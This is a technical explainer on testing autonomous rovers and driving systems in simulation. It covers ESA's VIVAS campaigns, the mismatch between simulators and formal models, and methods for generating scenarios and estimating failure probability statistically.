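Overestimates are safer than underestimates, which could leave the rover without power halfway through a plan. But overestimating how long a drive will take wastes time, because the planner will schedule less work for the day. Checking only whether the rover reached its goals would not reveal this problem. Testing the estimator alone and measuring only its average error wouldn't either, because a ten-minute error that is harmless in one plan may leave no time for the last sample in another.

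### Sixty detections in 108 runs

For the object campaign, the team ran one simulation for each of the 108 combinations of route, time of day, object position and object type. To measure false alarms, they sent the rover to every cell of a terrain without unusual objects.

| | Tested | Counted | Rate in the simulator | 95% range | Specification for the detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects detected | 108 runs | 60 | 56% | 46 to 65% | 80% |
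| False alarms | 132 images | 5 | 4% | 2 to 9% | 16% |

The ranges, which are not ESA's, show the sampling error for these counts, assuming every run and image was an independent trial. On that assumption, chance cannot explain either difference. A detection rate of 80% would give about 86 detections in 108 runs, and a false-alarm rate of 16% would give about 21 false alarms in 132 images.

The trials were not independent, however, so the real uncertainty is greater. Each of the six object positions appears in 18 runs, and if a ridge hid the object at one position, all 18 could fail. A count of detections by position would show this, but ESA publishes only the total. The false-alarm images all come from a three-by-three grid of cells measuring 9 by 9 metres. One rock that causes false alarms could appear in several of these images, and most of the rocks elsewhere on Mars that might cause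 them are absent.

ESA urges caution about the false-alarm rate because the terrain was so small, and calls the campaign "initial". The agency's project record lists VIVAS at technology readiness level 3 out of 9, which corresponds to a proof of concept. The percentages are therefore not predictions for a real rover.

### What could account for the gap

ESA attributes the lower detection rate to "uncertainties and inaccuracies that emerge at system level", which does not identify a specific cause. Unfamiliar terrain is probably not the main one. The team trained the network on 1,200 images from one zone of the simulated terrain and validated it on 1,200 images from another, which was also the source of the 219 patches with novel objects. If the 80% reflects those tests, it already includes the effect of new terrain. However, ESA calls the figure a "spec", so it may be a target rather than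 a measurement.

The percentages also measure different things. The system-level figure is the share of simulations in which the rover reports the object, and in any one simulation the rover may photograph the object several times or not at all. If the detector catches 80% of the objects that the rover photographs, the rover could have photographed the object in only 75 of the 108 runs and still produced 60 detections. The detector would then be working as specified, and the route or the cameras would explain the missing detections. If the rover photographed every object several times, 56% would be a worse result than it looks, because the detector had several chances in each run.

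It is also unclear whether the 16% false-alarm figure refers to patches or whole images. ESA's totals imply 66 patches per image, and one high-scoring patch is enough to flag the whole image, so on the same set of images the false-alarm rate for images must be at least as high as the average rate for patches. If the 16% refers to patches, the simulator's images must have been much easier than those used for the specification, whereas the comparison is fairer if it refers to images.

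Alternatively, the detector's scores may have been lower overall in the simulator, which would reduce both detections and false alarms, as a stricter threshold would. If the scores for pictures with and without objects follow two bell curves of equal width, the specification puts the centres of the curves 1.8 standard deviations apart, and the simulator results put them 1.9 apart. By this rough calculation, which ignores the difference between runs and images, the detector distinguished objects from terrain about as well as it was meant to.

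This supports ESA's suggestion of lowering the threshold. If the calculation is right, a threshold that let false alarms rise to 16% would bring detections back to about 80%. But a lower threshold cannot help if the rover never photographed the object. The team could tell whether the rover missed an object in its images or never photographed it by checking in the simulator whether the object was in view during each of the 48 failed runs. If detections do not change the rover's route, the team could also use the saved images to recalculate the results for other thresholds, but they would need new runs to confirm the one they chose.

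ESA also suggests retraining the network on images from the campaign that it ignored or flagged by mistake. The false alarms are suitable because they show ordinary terrain that the network needs to learn. Ignored images are riskier, since some may contain objects the network missed, and training on those would teach it to rebuild them. Genilotti and colleagues measured the effect of such contamination on the Curiosity images by making novel examples 5% of the training data. The score of their best method, which stores examples of normal patches, fell from 0.80 to 0.40 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Most of the other methods changed little. They did not test an autoencoder this way, but it would be sensible to keep every picture that contains an object out of the training set.

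### The same gap in driving

Autonomous-driving researchers have compared component and system results on a larger scale. They test a network offline, by comparing its outputs with recorded correct answers, and then let it drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) reports such a comparison for 82 versions of a driving model in the CARLA simulator. Two earlier offline error measures designed to predict driving success had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. A new measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69.

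A better offline measure can narrow the gap further. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between the distance error of predicted paths and driving scores. A composite measure that also accounts for collisions, road boundaries and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. The study covered only eight systems, and the two rankings still differed in places. SafeDrive had the best offline collision score and ranked third on the composite but fifth on the driving score, which the researchers attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

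Component errors can also be harmless. *MoDitector* (2025) added random noise to the outputs of a driving system's perception, prediction and planning modules, and only extreme noise reliably caused the whole system to fail. By contrast, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) found that large offline errors always led to severe safety violations, although offline tests missed many violations that appeared in driving. The two studies may disagree because the networks in the 2021 study controlled the steering directly, with no separate planner to compensate for a bad output.

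The gap also appears in tests that include a physical vehicle. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares offline tests with these vehicle-in-the-loop runs. For the camera model, none of the five disturbances that caused the largest offline squared errors was among the five with the highest failure rates in the vehicle. A team that used the offline ranking to choose its vehicle tests would have started with disturbances that were not the most likely to cause failures.

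In driving, much of the gap comes from feedback, because a small steering error changes the next camera image, which can lead to a larger error. The rover's object campaign had no such feedback, since the rover only reported what it found and continued on its route. Its missed detections must therefore have come from the pictures it took, the scores it gave them or the way the team counted.

### When a detection changes the plan

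The third campaign added feedback. When the detector flagged an object, the rover had to stop its work, travel to the object, analyse it, return to its original path and resume the plan. The team tried different routes, with objects on and off the path. ESA reports that the rover could do this in the tests, which used a small grid and objects that were not too far away.

ESA also concludes that the rover's trajectories need optimisation before practical use. The rover backtracks from the object to its original path, even when the next planned stop is closer to the object than to the place where the rover turned off. Driving straight on from the object could save time but might skip a planned stop, so tests of an optimised planner should check that the rover still makes every stop. If it must visit stop A and later stop B, the monitor can use the formula from the cut-in scenario, F(A ∧ X(F(B))).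 A separate limit on the length of the drive would detect unnecessary backtracking. Testing the detector alone could not reveal skipped stops or unnecessary backtracking, because both occur after a correct detection.

False alarms also cause more trouble when the rover acts on them, and ESA recommends further tests of this case. At the measured rate of 4% per image, a rover that takes 15 independent pictures has a 44% chance of at least one false alarm. If the team lowered the threshold until the rate reached 16%, the chance would rise to 93%. That might be acceptable for a rover that only sends suggestions to scientists, since it would find more objects. A rover that drives to everything it flags would make an unnecessary detour on most days, so the two modes probably need different thresholds.

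ESA has since funded work on both the rover's planning technology and the test method. FBK's *ExploDTwin* page describes a project that ran until May 2025 and developed digital twins (simulations updated with data from the real machine) for planning and fault diagnosis. In another project, scheduled to end in March 2026, FBK and GMV UK used VIVAS to test an AI-based positioning and navigation system in a road simulator, with a "safety cage" that monitors the AI's outputs.

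## When a scenario does not happen in the simulator: causes and repairs

The model checker found a witness trace for all 144 highway scenarios, but no agent's runs produced more than 90 of them. Goyal and colleagues attribute this mainly to two mismatches between the symbolic model and CARLA: the vehicles accelerate and brake differently, and the ego does not drive as modeled. They don't say how many scenarios failed because of each mismatch. A scenario can also fail to happen because the timing of the commands drifts, or happen but not be counted because the cells are too narrow or the mapping from simulator coordinates to cells is wrong. Repairs can take anywhere from minutes to weeks of simulation, so testers should find the cause before they change anything.

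### Finding the cause

A tester can diagnose a run from the witness trace, the commands generated from it and the recording:

1. Convert the witness trace into the simulator's log format and run the monitor on it. The trace contains the scenario by construction, so if the monitor misses it, the mapping or the formula is wrong. Parking cars in known cells in CARLA also tests the conversion of coordinates.
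2. Follow each of the other cars from lane to lane. If one never reached its planned lane, it may have hit the other. Goyal and colleagues saw such collisions during lane changes, because acceleration and braking vary between CARLA's vehicle models.
3. If the lanes are right, measure how far the car was from its cell. Misses of a metre or two in many runs suggest that the cell is too narrow.
4. If the miss is larger, find out which vehicle was in the wrong place.

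For the last check, take the moment when the other car finishes the command that should bring it into the cell, and compare it with the corresponding step of the witness trace. The car's lead over the ego differs from the planned lead by:

(extra distance the other car drove) − 5 × (its delay in seconds) − (distance the ego is ahead of its 5 m/s plan)

In the double cut-in, car 2 should finish its lane change at 5 seconds with a lead of 13 metres over the ego. CARLA's lane change is longer, so at 6 m/s the car finishes a second late and 6.3 metres further along the road. If the ego holds 5 m/s, the lead is 6.3 − 5 = 1.3 metres too long, which is well within the cell's margin. A large error in the first two terms suggests a problem with the other car or its commands, and a large third term suggests a problem with the ego.

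| Cause | Sign in the recording | Repair | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty mapping | The video shows the scenario, but the monitor misses it | Correct the mapping | Monitoring only |
| Cells too narrow | Right lanes, right order, small misses | Widen the cells | Monitoring only |
| Timing drift | The other car finishes its commands early or late | Change the commands, or use a timed model | Simulation, and the searches if the model changes |
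| Different vehicle dynamics | Accelerations exceed the model's limits, or the other cars collide | Measure the vehicles and refit the constants | Searches and simulation |
| Ego unlike its model | The ego is ahead of its plan, behind it, stationary or in another lane | Make the other cars react, or model the uncertainty | Simulation, and the searches if the model changes |

Comparing agents also helps find the cause, because all four faced the same commands. The likely cause is the mapping, the commands or the vehicle dynamics if a scenario fails for every agent, and the agent's driving if it fails for only one. When the other cars started 4 metres ahead instead of 4 metres behind, Interfuser's compliant runs rose from 216 to 306, while those of TF++ fell. This may be because Interfuser tends to run ahead of the planned ego and TF++ tends to lag behind it, which the recordings could confirm.

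### Repairing the cells, the commands and the constants

Widening the cells only requires the tester to run the monitor again on saved recordings, but each extra metre of margin makes neighbouring cells overlap by two more metres, so more runs count as the scenario even though the cars did not make the planned movement. A stricter alternative is to shrink the cells in the symbolic model, so that the model checker's traces place the cars closer to the middle of each cell. In the five-step trace for the double cut-in, car 2 is only 0.4 metres inside its first cell. However, shrinking the 14-metre cell 2 by 3.5 metres at each end would make the scenario impossible, because both cars have to end up in that cell more than 7 metres apart.

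Most of the timing drift probably comes from slow lane changes. The symbolic model completes every lane change in one second, while CARLA's cars need 12 metres at any speed. With the ego at a steady 5 m/s, one lane change alters the other car's lead as follows:

| Speed of the other car | Change in lead in the witness trace | Change in lead in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | −3.1 m | −18 m |
| 3 m/s | −2.2 m | −8 m |
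| 4 m/s | −1.2 m | −3 m |
| 6 m/s | +0.7 m | +2 m |
| 12 m/s | +6.4 m | +7 m |

At 2 m/s the error is about 15 metres, more than the length of a cell. One extra constraint in the symbolic model could forbid lane changes below 4 m/s and remove most of this error. But the tests would then lose all slow lane changes, including the kind that Interfuser drove into in the 2023 study.

A better model of time would keep them. Goyal and colleagues propose timed or hybrid versions of the SMV language. In a timed model, a transition can last any length of time, so a slow lane change could take six seconds. A hybrid model also describes continuous movement between transitions. Both make the search harder. For example, requiring speed times duration to equal 12 metres is a non-linear constraint unless the engineer allows only a few fixed speeds for lane changes. The searches in the 2023 study were quick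 enough to allow for the extra computation, but the slowest ones in 2025 left little time for it.

CARLA's cars reached 12 m/s² when accelerating and −15 m/s² when braking, whereas the limits in the symbolic model were 5.6 and −4.6 m/s². This difference affects position less than the figures suggest, because the commands specify distances. A car that accelerated at a constant 12 m/s² would finish the first two commands of the double cut-in in 1.6 seconds instead of 2, which changes its lead by about 2 metres. The variation between vehicle models is a bigger problem because it makes the other cars run into each other.

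To refit the constants, a tester can drive each vehicle model at full throttle, brake it fully and have it change lanes at several speeds. The constants in the symbolic model should describe what all the chosen vehicles can do reliably, rather than the peak values measured. Bounded search returns the shortest traces, so with a limit of 12 m/s² the traces would have cars reach top speed in a single second, and the slower vehicle models could not follow them. Using one vehicle model for both cars takes even less work, but the tests then contain no trucks or vans. After any change to the constants, the tester also has to generate new witness traces and repeat all the simulations.

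### When the ego departs from its plan

The agents' speed fluctuated by up to 1 m/s around the planned 5 m/s. Fluctuations that cancel out do little harm, but an agent that keeps to 6 m/s gets a metre further ahead of its plan every second. With the 3-metre margins, the cells ahead of and behind the ego are 20 metres long. A car aimed at the middle of one can therefore be off by up to 10 metres, an error it reaches after about ten seconds at 6 m/s. No fixed list of commands can reliably produce a much longer scenario, and a scenario in which one car changes lane four times takes more than 20 seconds.

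TCP and LAV depart from the plan more abruptly. TCP may stop beside another car even though its own lane is clear, and the other cars then finish their manoeuvre far down the road. When LAV changes lane at the start, the grid moves sideways with it, so a car that should be on its left may be directly ahead.

The most effective repair is to make the other cars react to the ego. A car would then change lane only once it is 10 metres ahead of the ego, however fast the ego is going. Goyal and colleagues wanted to do this but found that ScenarioRunner lacked the necessary behaviours and conditions. Gamage and Gamage's 2026 compiler produces this kind of cut-in for CARLA, so the obstacle may no longer exist.

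When the other cars react to the ego, each agent under test faces different traffic, which makes the agents harder to compare. Some conditions may also never come true. For example, a car ahead of a stopped ego cannot drop behind it without reversing. Every command that waits for a condition therefore needs a time limit. A condition based only on distance can trigger a cut-in while the ego is approaching fast, so it should also include the difference in speed.

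Goyal and colleagues also suggest adding uncertainty to the ego model, for example by letting its speed vary between 4 and 6 m/s. Done naively, this could make matters worse, because the model checker looks for only one run in which the scenario happens. It may choose whichever ego speed makes the scenario easiest, and the real agent may drive at another. The tester needs a set of commands that works for every ego speed in the range. Finding one is harder than finding a counterexample to a trap property, because an opponent in effect chooses the ego's speed. A simpler approximation keeps the planned speed at 5 m/s and shrinks the target cells a little more with each second of the trace.

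### Crashes in runs that went off plan

Leaving a non-compliant run out of the coverage figure is conservative, because it can lower the figure but never raise it. However, leaving the run out of the failure count can make the agent look safer than it is. If an agent always hits car 1 just after the first configuration, so hard that the second never occurs, its coverage of that scenario would be zero, and a table of crashes in compliant runs would show no failures.

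Testers should investigate these crashes before repairing the mismatch, because new commands may also remove the crash. They can save the inputs, repeat the run a few times and check whether the ego could have stopped, using the braking they measured in CARLA rather than the model's 4.6 m/s². If it could have, they should add the sequence of cells that led to the crash to the list of abstract scenarios, so that they can target it in later campaigns. If no driver could have avoided the crash, the environment model or the commands allowed unreasonable traffic and need correcting.

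### From the simulator to the road

All these repairs make the symbolic model and the commands match CARLA, but CARLA may simulate real roads inaccurately. Goyal and colleagues treat the simulator as the "ground truth" and report no tests outside it. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors that such inaccuracy can cause. False confidence arises when the simulator fails to expose failures that occur in reality, and false alarms are simulated failures that do not occur in reality. They reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, in which CARLA was the most common simulator. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Many more compared images, detections or trajectories, but a more realistic image does not guarantee the same test verdict as in reality.

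An early direct comparison came from Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated 1,294 variants of one scenario, in which a car running the Apollo driving software turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The requirement was G(distance > 2.5 m), measured from the centre of the car, and 2% of the variants violated it. They then ran seven variants on the real track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy:

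| Verdict in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

The simulator helped to find dangerous tests. If the 23 runs were independent, the unsafe ones would be this concentrated by chance less than 1% of the time. The percentages are very uncertain, since five failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 25% to 90%. Individual runs also differed a lot. One variant had a minimum distance of 5.85 metres in simulation, but in one of its three track runs the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy.

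Part of the difference arose because an operator had to start the dummy by hand. To remove that error, Fremont and colleagues measured the conditions in four track runs and simulated each run five times under those conditions. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point, while repeated simulations differed from one another by 1 to 4. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to produce similar runs but not to derive guarantees about the real car. Simulation was still valuable for choosing which tests to run on the track, where eight people needed half a day for setup and another half-day for about 25 runs.

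More recent work separates the causes of the gap. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small indoor vehicle around obstacles using either a single network that turns camera images into driving commands or a modular software system with a laser scanner. They also tested a mixed-reality set-up, in which a real vehicle drives while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data.

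| Software and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Pure simulation predicted some failures that did not happen in reality and missed others that did. The single network again failed all five runs when the real vehicle drove the difficult course using simulated images. The modular system stopped failing in reality when it received the true positions of the obstacles. Perception therefore explained these failures better than vehicle dynamics did. However, the experiment was small, and the network had learned from real images, so the simulated ones were unfamiliar to it. The CARLA agents would face the reverse change on a real road, from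 simulated images to real ones.

Testers can also check whether a simulated failure persists with real data by searching existing recordings for the situation in which the system failed. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Fremont, Seshia and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that does this search on labelled sensor data. The highway scenarios would suit it because each is already a formula over cells. However, a recording cannot respond to the agent, so testers can use it to check whether Interfuser detects a car that cuts in, but not whether Interfuser would stop in time.

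### Checking a model in a new environment

A model that fits one environment may not fit another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to measure this fit for models of perception. They divide the possible positions into tiles and record how often the system estimates each position when it is actually in a given tile. The model stores a range for each of these probabilities, and a probabilistic model checker computes the lowest chance of success that the ranges allow. In a new environment, they collect new data and calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within the old ranges.

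Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that walks to a target whose position it can only estimate. The median confidence across the tiles was 0.65 to 0.78 in the original environment and zero in ten altered ones. However, the altered environments were easy to recognise, since the agent's success rate there had fallen from 100% to about 50% or less. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not say for certain whether those environments still fitted the model. A median can also hide a few tiles where the model is badly wrong, and the accident may happen in one of them.

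Wider ranges are more likely to include a new environment, but they also allow worse perception, which lowers the guaranteed chance of success. Peper and colleagues tested two systems with only two state variables each, and they name scalability as the main limitation.

If a model does not hold everywhere, engineers can look for the conditions in which it does. Mitra and colleagues describe a method based on perception contracts, which limit how far the estimated state may be from the true one. The method starts with a large set of environments and checks whether the perception data conform to the contract and whether the contract is strict enough to keep the system safe. If either check fails, it shrinks the set and tries again. For an automated landing system, this produced ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which landing was safe. Each check needs images labelled with the true state.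 A simulator provides these labels automatically, but getting them from a real aircraft or car requires extra instruments and controlled tests.

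## Choosing between this and other ways of generating scenarios

A tester who only wants to see how Interfuser handles the double cut-in, where two cars move in front of the ego vehicle from both sides, does not need a model checker. The tester could script the scenario by hand and vary the speeds and distances, or use one of several tools to generate it. The tools differ in what the tester has to supply, how they choose the next run, and what the tester can claim afterwards.

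*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of describing a scenario. An engineer can fix the course of events and give ranges for the open values, such as a speed of 6 to 12 m/s. Or, as in VIVAS, the engineer can state only constraints, and any traffic that satisfies them counts as the scenario. Ranges are easy to use because a program can draw thousands of sets of inputs in seconds, but the engineer has to list everything that may vary. Constraints take less effort to write, and a monitor can check a recording against them, but a generator has to solve them to find even one example, and for some logics no algorithm can solve them in every case.

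### Searching within one scenario

Scenic is a programming language for describing traffic situations, with probability distributions for the values left open. A Scenic program for the double cut-in might make each car pull ahead of the ego and change lane once it is 5 to 15 metres in front. Every run uses a new random distance. VerifAI, a toolkit that uses Scenic, checks the recordings against formal properties and can use earlier results to choose the next values.

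Falsification is a search for a run that breaks a requirement. It can use Bayesian optimisation, with the smallest gap between the ego and another car as the score. A falsifier could begin with the inputs of Interfuser's crash in the double cut-in and find how much more room car 2 would have to leave to prevent the crash. The highway study could not determine this because it used only three starting positions.

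A crash found by falsification is a real failure in the simulator, and the tester has the exact inputs that caused it. A search that finds no crash supports a much weaker claim. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that falsification does not show how likely the system is to behave correctly.

Goyal and colleagues see the main difference as being that tools such as VerifAI vary the parameters of a scenario that an engineer has written, while VIVAS generates different sequences of events. The Scenic program above contains a double cut-in because someone thought of it. If nobody writes a program in which car 1 cuts in and then drops back beside the ego, sampling parameters won't test that case.

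Scenic is also weaker when a scenario has tight conditions, because it draws values at random and rejects draws that violate them. In the double cut-in, both cars end up in a cell 14 metres long and must be more than 7 metres apart. If a program drew their two positions independently and uniformly within the cell, it would reject three draws out of four. Rejecting starting positions takes almost no time, because it happens before the simulation begins. If the condition concerns something that happens during the run, each rejected draw uses simulator time. Neurohr and colleagues add that rejection sampling may never find a valid example, even if one exists. A bounded model checker will find any example of up to k steps if it has enough time and memory.

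### From a traffic description to a simulation with RoadLogic

OpenSCENARIO DSL is a standard language for describing scenarios by constraints, but it doesn't specify how a tool should find a scenario that satisfies them. RoadLogic, which Ničković and his co-authors published in March 2026, is the first open-source tool that finds such scenarios, according to its developers. In their running example, one car overtakes another. It starts 10 to 20 metres behind the other car in the same lane, moves to the lane on the left, gets 1 to 10 metres ahead, and finishes in the other car's lane, 5 to 10 metres in front of it.

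RoadLogic turns this description into a simulation in five steps:

1. It translates the description into a symbolic automaton, a state machine whose transitions carry conditions such as "same lane, and 5 to 10 metres ahead". Each phase of the manoeuvre becomes a state.
2. It writes the automaton as an answer-set program, which is a list of facts and logical rules. The road becomes a grid of cells, each 1 metre long and one lane wide, and time advances in steps of, for example, one second. Further rules forbid collisions, stopping after the start, and two lane changes in quick succession.
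3. The solver Clingo looks for a plan that follows all the rules. At every step it picks one change of speed and one sideways movement, possibly none, for each vehicle. It lengthens the plan step by step until the vehicles have met all the conditions in order.
4. The plan becomes a series of waypoints with deadlines. A motion planner called FrenetiX drives each vehicle to its waypoints in the CommonRoad simulator. It repeatedly generates short candidate paths, discards those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and follows the one with the lowest cost.
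5. A monitor built from the same automaton checks the recording. If the manoeuvre did not happen, RoadLogic discards the run and makes a new plan.

RoadLogic's developers prefer answer-set programming to SMT solving partly because SMT solvers typically need a fixed number of steps in advance. This matters little when comparing RoadLogic with VIVAS, since bounded model checking also extends the search step by step. Precision matters more, because RoadLogic plans in whole metres while nuXmv works with exact fractions. The four-step version of the double cut-in failed in the highway model by less than 2 centimetres, so on a one-metre grid, whether it was possible would depend on rounding.

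The developers tested RoadLogic on seven descriptions, including car-following, several kinds of overtaking and avoiding a parked car. They generated ten simulations for each, and all 70 matched their descriptions. Most took minutes to generate, and simulation usually took longer than planning. Planning took most of the time only for an overtaking manoeuvre in which the slower car has to keep its lane, because it needs a longer plan.

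The ten simulations of each description were very similar, because Clingo usually makes a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one. To get more variety, the developers solved 50 problems per description, each with random starting distances and random limits on the vehicles' motion. The simulations then differed much more, but some did not match their descriptions and others never got past the time limit. The developers measured variety by comparing which grid cells the vehicles occupied, so two runs along the same path at different speeds count as identical.

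The perfect result in the first experiment is not comparable with the compliance rates of the four CARLA agents, because FrenetiX drove every vehicle towards waypoints that RoadLogic had chosen, so no vehicle chose its own route. If a tester replaced one of them with Interfuser, it could spoil the scenario, as it did in the highway study. FrenetiX would still be useful for the other cars. Unlike the fixed commands in the highway study, it avoids collisions, so it might prevent some unreasonable crashes, but it might also fail to perform the tight cut-ins that a tester wants.

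One simulation satisfied the overtaking description in an unintended way. The faster car moved into the left lane, and the slower car later moved into the same lane behind it. The developers present such results as a way to discover unexpected situations, but they ruled this one out by requiring the slower car to stay in its lane. VIVAS scenarios can also be satisfied by unintended behavior between their two configurations.

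### Solving for a whole test suite

RoadLogic needed random inputs to produce varied tests. *TSC2CARLA* (Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the variety of a test suite before running it. Engineers draw a scenario as a Traffic Sequence Chart, a series of pictures with a precise logical meaning. The double cut-in would need one picture for each configuration, separated by an empty box that allows anything to happen in between. The software translates the chart into an SMT formula, finds many solutions and calculates how different they are, a step VIVAS lacks.

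TSC2CARLA solves the whole scenario before the simulation starts, while Scenic can generate each moment during the run. A team can therefore reuse TSC2CARLA's finished test suite for other driving systems, as Goyal and colleagues did with their witness traces. As with those traces, the drawback of making the suite in advance is that the real ego may not drive as it does in the chart. In the developers' example of a cyclist hidden behind another vehicle, the chart gives the ego a constant speed of 12.5 m/s.

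TAF, a tool from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, is for tests where the layout is the difficult part. The user defines a data model in XML, and the tool combines random sampling with an SMT solver to produce varied examples (*TAF*). One of these models describes crop fields for testing an agricultural robot. The number of elements can vary from test to test, and the user can add constraints between them. *TAF User Manual* (Bouziat, Guiochet and colleagues, 2025) documents version 2.0.

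Goyal and colleagues note that TAF constrains the initial conditions of a test and does not support general requirements on the order of events. For the double cut-in, it could set the number of cars, their starting positions and the weather, but someone would have to script the manoeuvre. VIVAS does not support TAF's more complex data structures or constraints of the form "every row contains at least one plant". A team testing a field robot would probably get more from TAF, since little around the robot moves.

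### Running every sequence of disturbances

All the methods described so far run a selection of tests. Mancini, Mari and colleagues (2013), in *System Level Formal Verification via Model Checking Driven Simulation*, ran every test in a finite set. They tested an engine's fuel controller, an example supplied with the modelling tool Simulink. The controller has three sensors that can fail for a second at a time, and the requirement was that a variable for the fuel-air mixture never stay at zero for more than one second.

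The engineers modelled only the disturbances for the model checker, not the controller, with rules for which faults may occur and when. The explicit-state model checker CMurphi then took 29 minutes to list all 4,023,955 permitted sequences of faults over 100 seconds. Many sequences begin in the same way, so a second program inserted commands to save the simulator's state and return to it later. If two sequences are identical for the first 60 seconds, the simulator has to compute those seconds only once.

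With 64 simulators in parallel, using saved states cut the campaign from almost 13 days to 3 days and 9 hours. Loading a saved state let a run skip 92% of its steps on average, but the total time fell only by a factor of 3.8, presumably because saving and loading the states took up much of the time saved.

The controller passed, as Mancini and colleagues had expected. This is a stronger result than any pass in VIVAS, because no sequence in the set can break the requirement in this simulator. But the set is smaller than "every sequence of faults" suggests. The total is exactly the number of ways to place at most three faults in 99 seconds, each in one of three sensors and no two in neighbouring seconds:

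1 + 3 × 99 + 9 × 4,753 + 27 × 147,440 = 4,023,955

The four terms are the numbers of sequences with zero, one, two and three faults, so the pass does not cover a run with four faults.

The double cut-in has too many possible sequences for this approach. Suppose each of the other cars has five choices every second: speed up, hold its speed, brake, or change lane to the left or right. Two cars then have 25 combinations of choices per second, which makes 9.8 million sequences in five seconds. At 5 minutes a run, one machine would need 93 years to run them all. Excluding impossible manoeuvres would shorten the list, but not enough for most teams.

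The method also assumes a deterministic system, which a driving agent may not be. Exhaustive runs are better suited to equipment with a short list of possible faults. Mancini and colleagues mention an earlier project in which CMurphi drove ESA's satellite simulator SIMSAT to check operating procedures. The same approach could test parts of a rover.

### Estimating how often the system fails

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of failure from randomly chosen runs. It requires a probability distribution for the inputs, and the result applies only to that distribution. Mancini and colleagues write that their exhaustive method gives a precise answer for a finite set of scenarios, while statistical methods can handle infinitely many scenarios but give a statistical answer.

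For the double cut-in, engineers could measure speeds and distances in recorded traffic and draw each run's values from those measurements. If n runs all pass, then with confidence C the probability of failure is at most:

1 − (1 − C)<sup>1/n</sup>

If 299 random runs all finished without a crash, they would show with 95% confidence that the probability of a crash is below 1%. In the highway study's set-up, that many runs would take one machine 25 to 50 hours. The 12 runs that VIVAS made of each scenario can't support such a claim, whatever their results, because the engineers picked the inputs from a fixed list. For the same reason, one crash in those 12 runs would not mean that the agent fails in 8% of cut-ins.

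Vin and colleagues reduce the number of runs by combining simulation with proof. In their tool, ScenicProver, an engineer divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, stating what it guarantees and under what assumptions. The engineer can prove a contract in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, test it in simulation, or assume it holds. ScenicProver then derives what these results imply for the whole system.

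They demonstrated this on an emergency braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The manufacturers' specifications guarantee the accuracy of the radar for sufficiently wide vehicles and of the laser in air free of rain and snow. In the 35% of cases where both guarantees apply, the system uses the median of the three readings, so one bad camera estimate has little effect. A proof covers those cases, and simulation is used for the other 65%. They also tested a drone that flies along a wall in wind, where proofs covered 53% of the cases.

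| System | Confidence | Probability of meeting the requirement, simulation of all cases | With proofs for some cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 8 hours | 99.8% | At least 91.55% | At least 94.59% |
| Drone, 8 hours | 99.9% | At least 99.61% | At least 99.81% |

The drone figures are consistent with no run having failed. About 1,770 successful runs give a lower bound of 99.61%. If proofs resolve 53% of the cases, the same number of simulations is enough for about 3,770 cases, and the bound rises to about 99.8%. For emergency braking, 15 minutes with proofs gave a better bound than 8 hours without them.

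These bounds depend on the assumed contracts. If the laser sensor is less accurate in clear air than its specification states, the proof no longer applies, and the simulations will not reveal the error because they skip those cases. The braking study also modeled the camera by adding a small random error to the true distance, instead of running a neural network.

Writing the proofs used to be a serious obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, while Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by the AI cannot produce a false result, though the contracts still have to describe the right behaviour.

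A proof for the double cut-in would need the additional assumption that cars cutting in leave enough room to stop, because braking cannot prevent a crash if a car moves in half a metre ahead. Simulations could cover the closer cut-ins. The driving agent would also need components with clear inputs and outputs. A contract could refer to Interfuser's readable description of the scene, whereas TCP provides less that a contract could refer to.

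### Reusing runs for longer journeys

A probability estimate normally applies to one scenario, so a new scenario needs new runs. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) simulated a neural driving controller separately on a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve, then reused recordings of those runs to estimate how it would perform on routes that combine them.

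Simply multiplying the four success rates would be wrong, because a car may enter the intersection faster after a straight road than it did in the separate test. Pomalapally and colleagues therefore give each intersection recording a weight:

weight = (how often cars leave the straight road in this state) / (how often the intersection tests began in it)

If cars leave the straight road at 10 m/s twice as often as the intersection tests began at that speed, the recordings of those tests count double. The method also carries the monitor's state from one piece of road to the next. One requirement allows only one near-stop on the whole route, so the monitor has to record whether the car has already nearly stopped.

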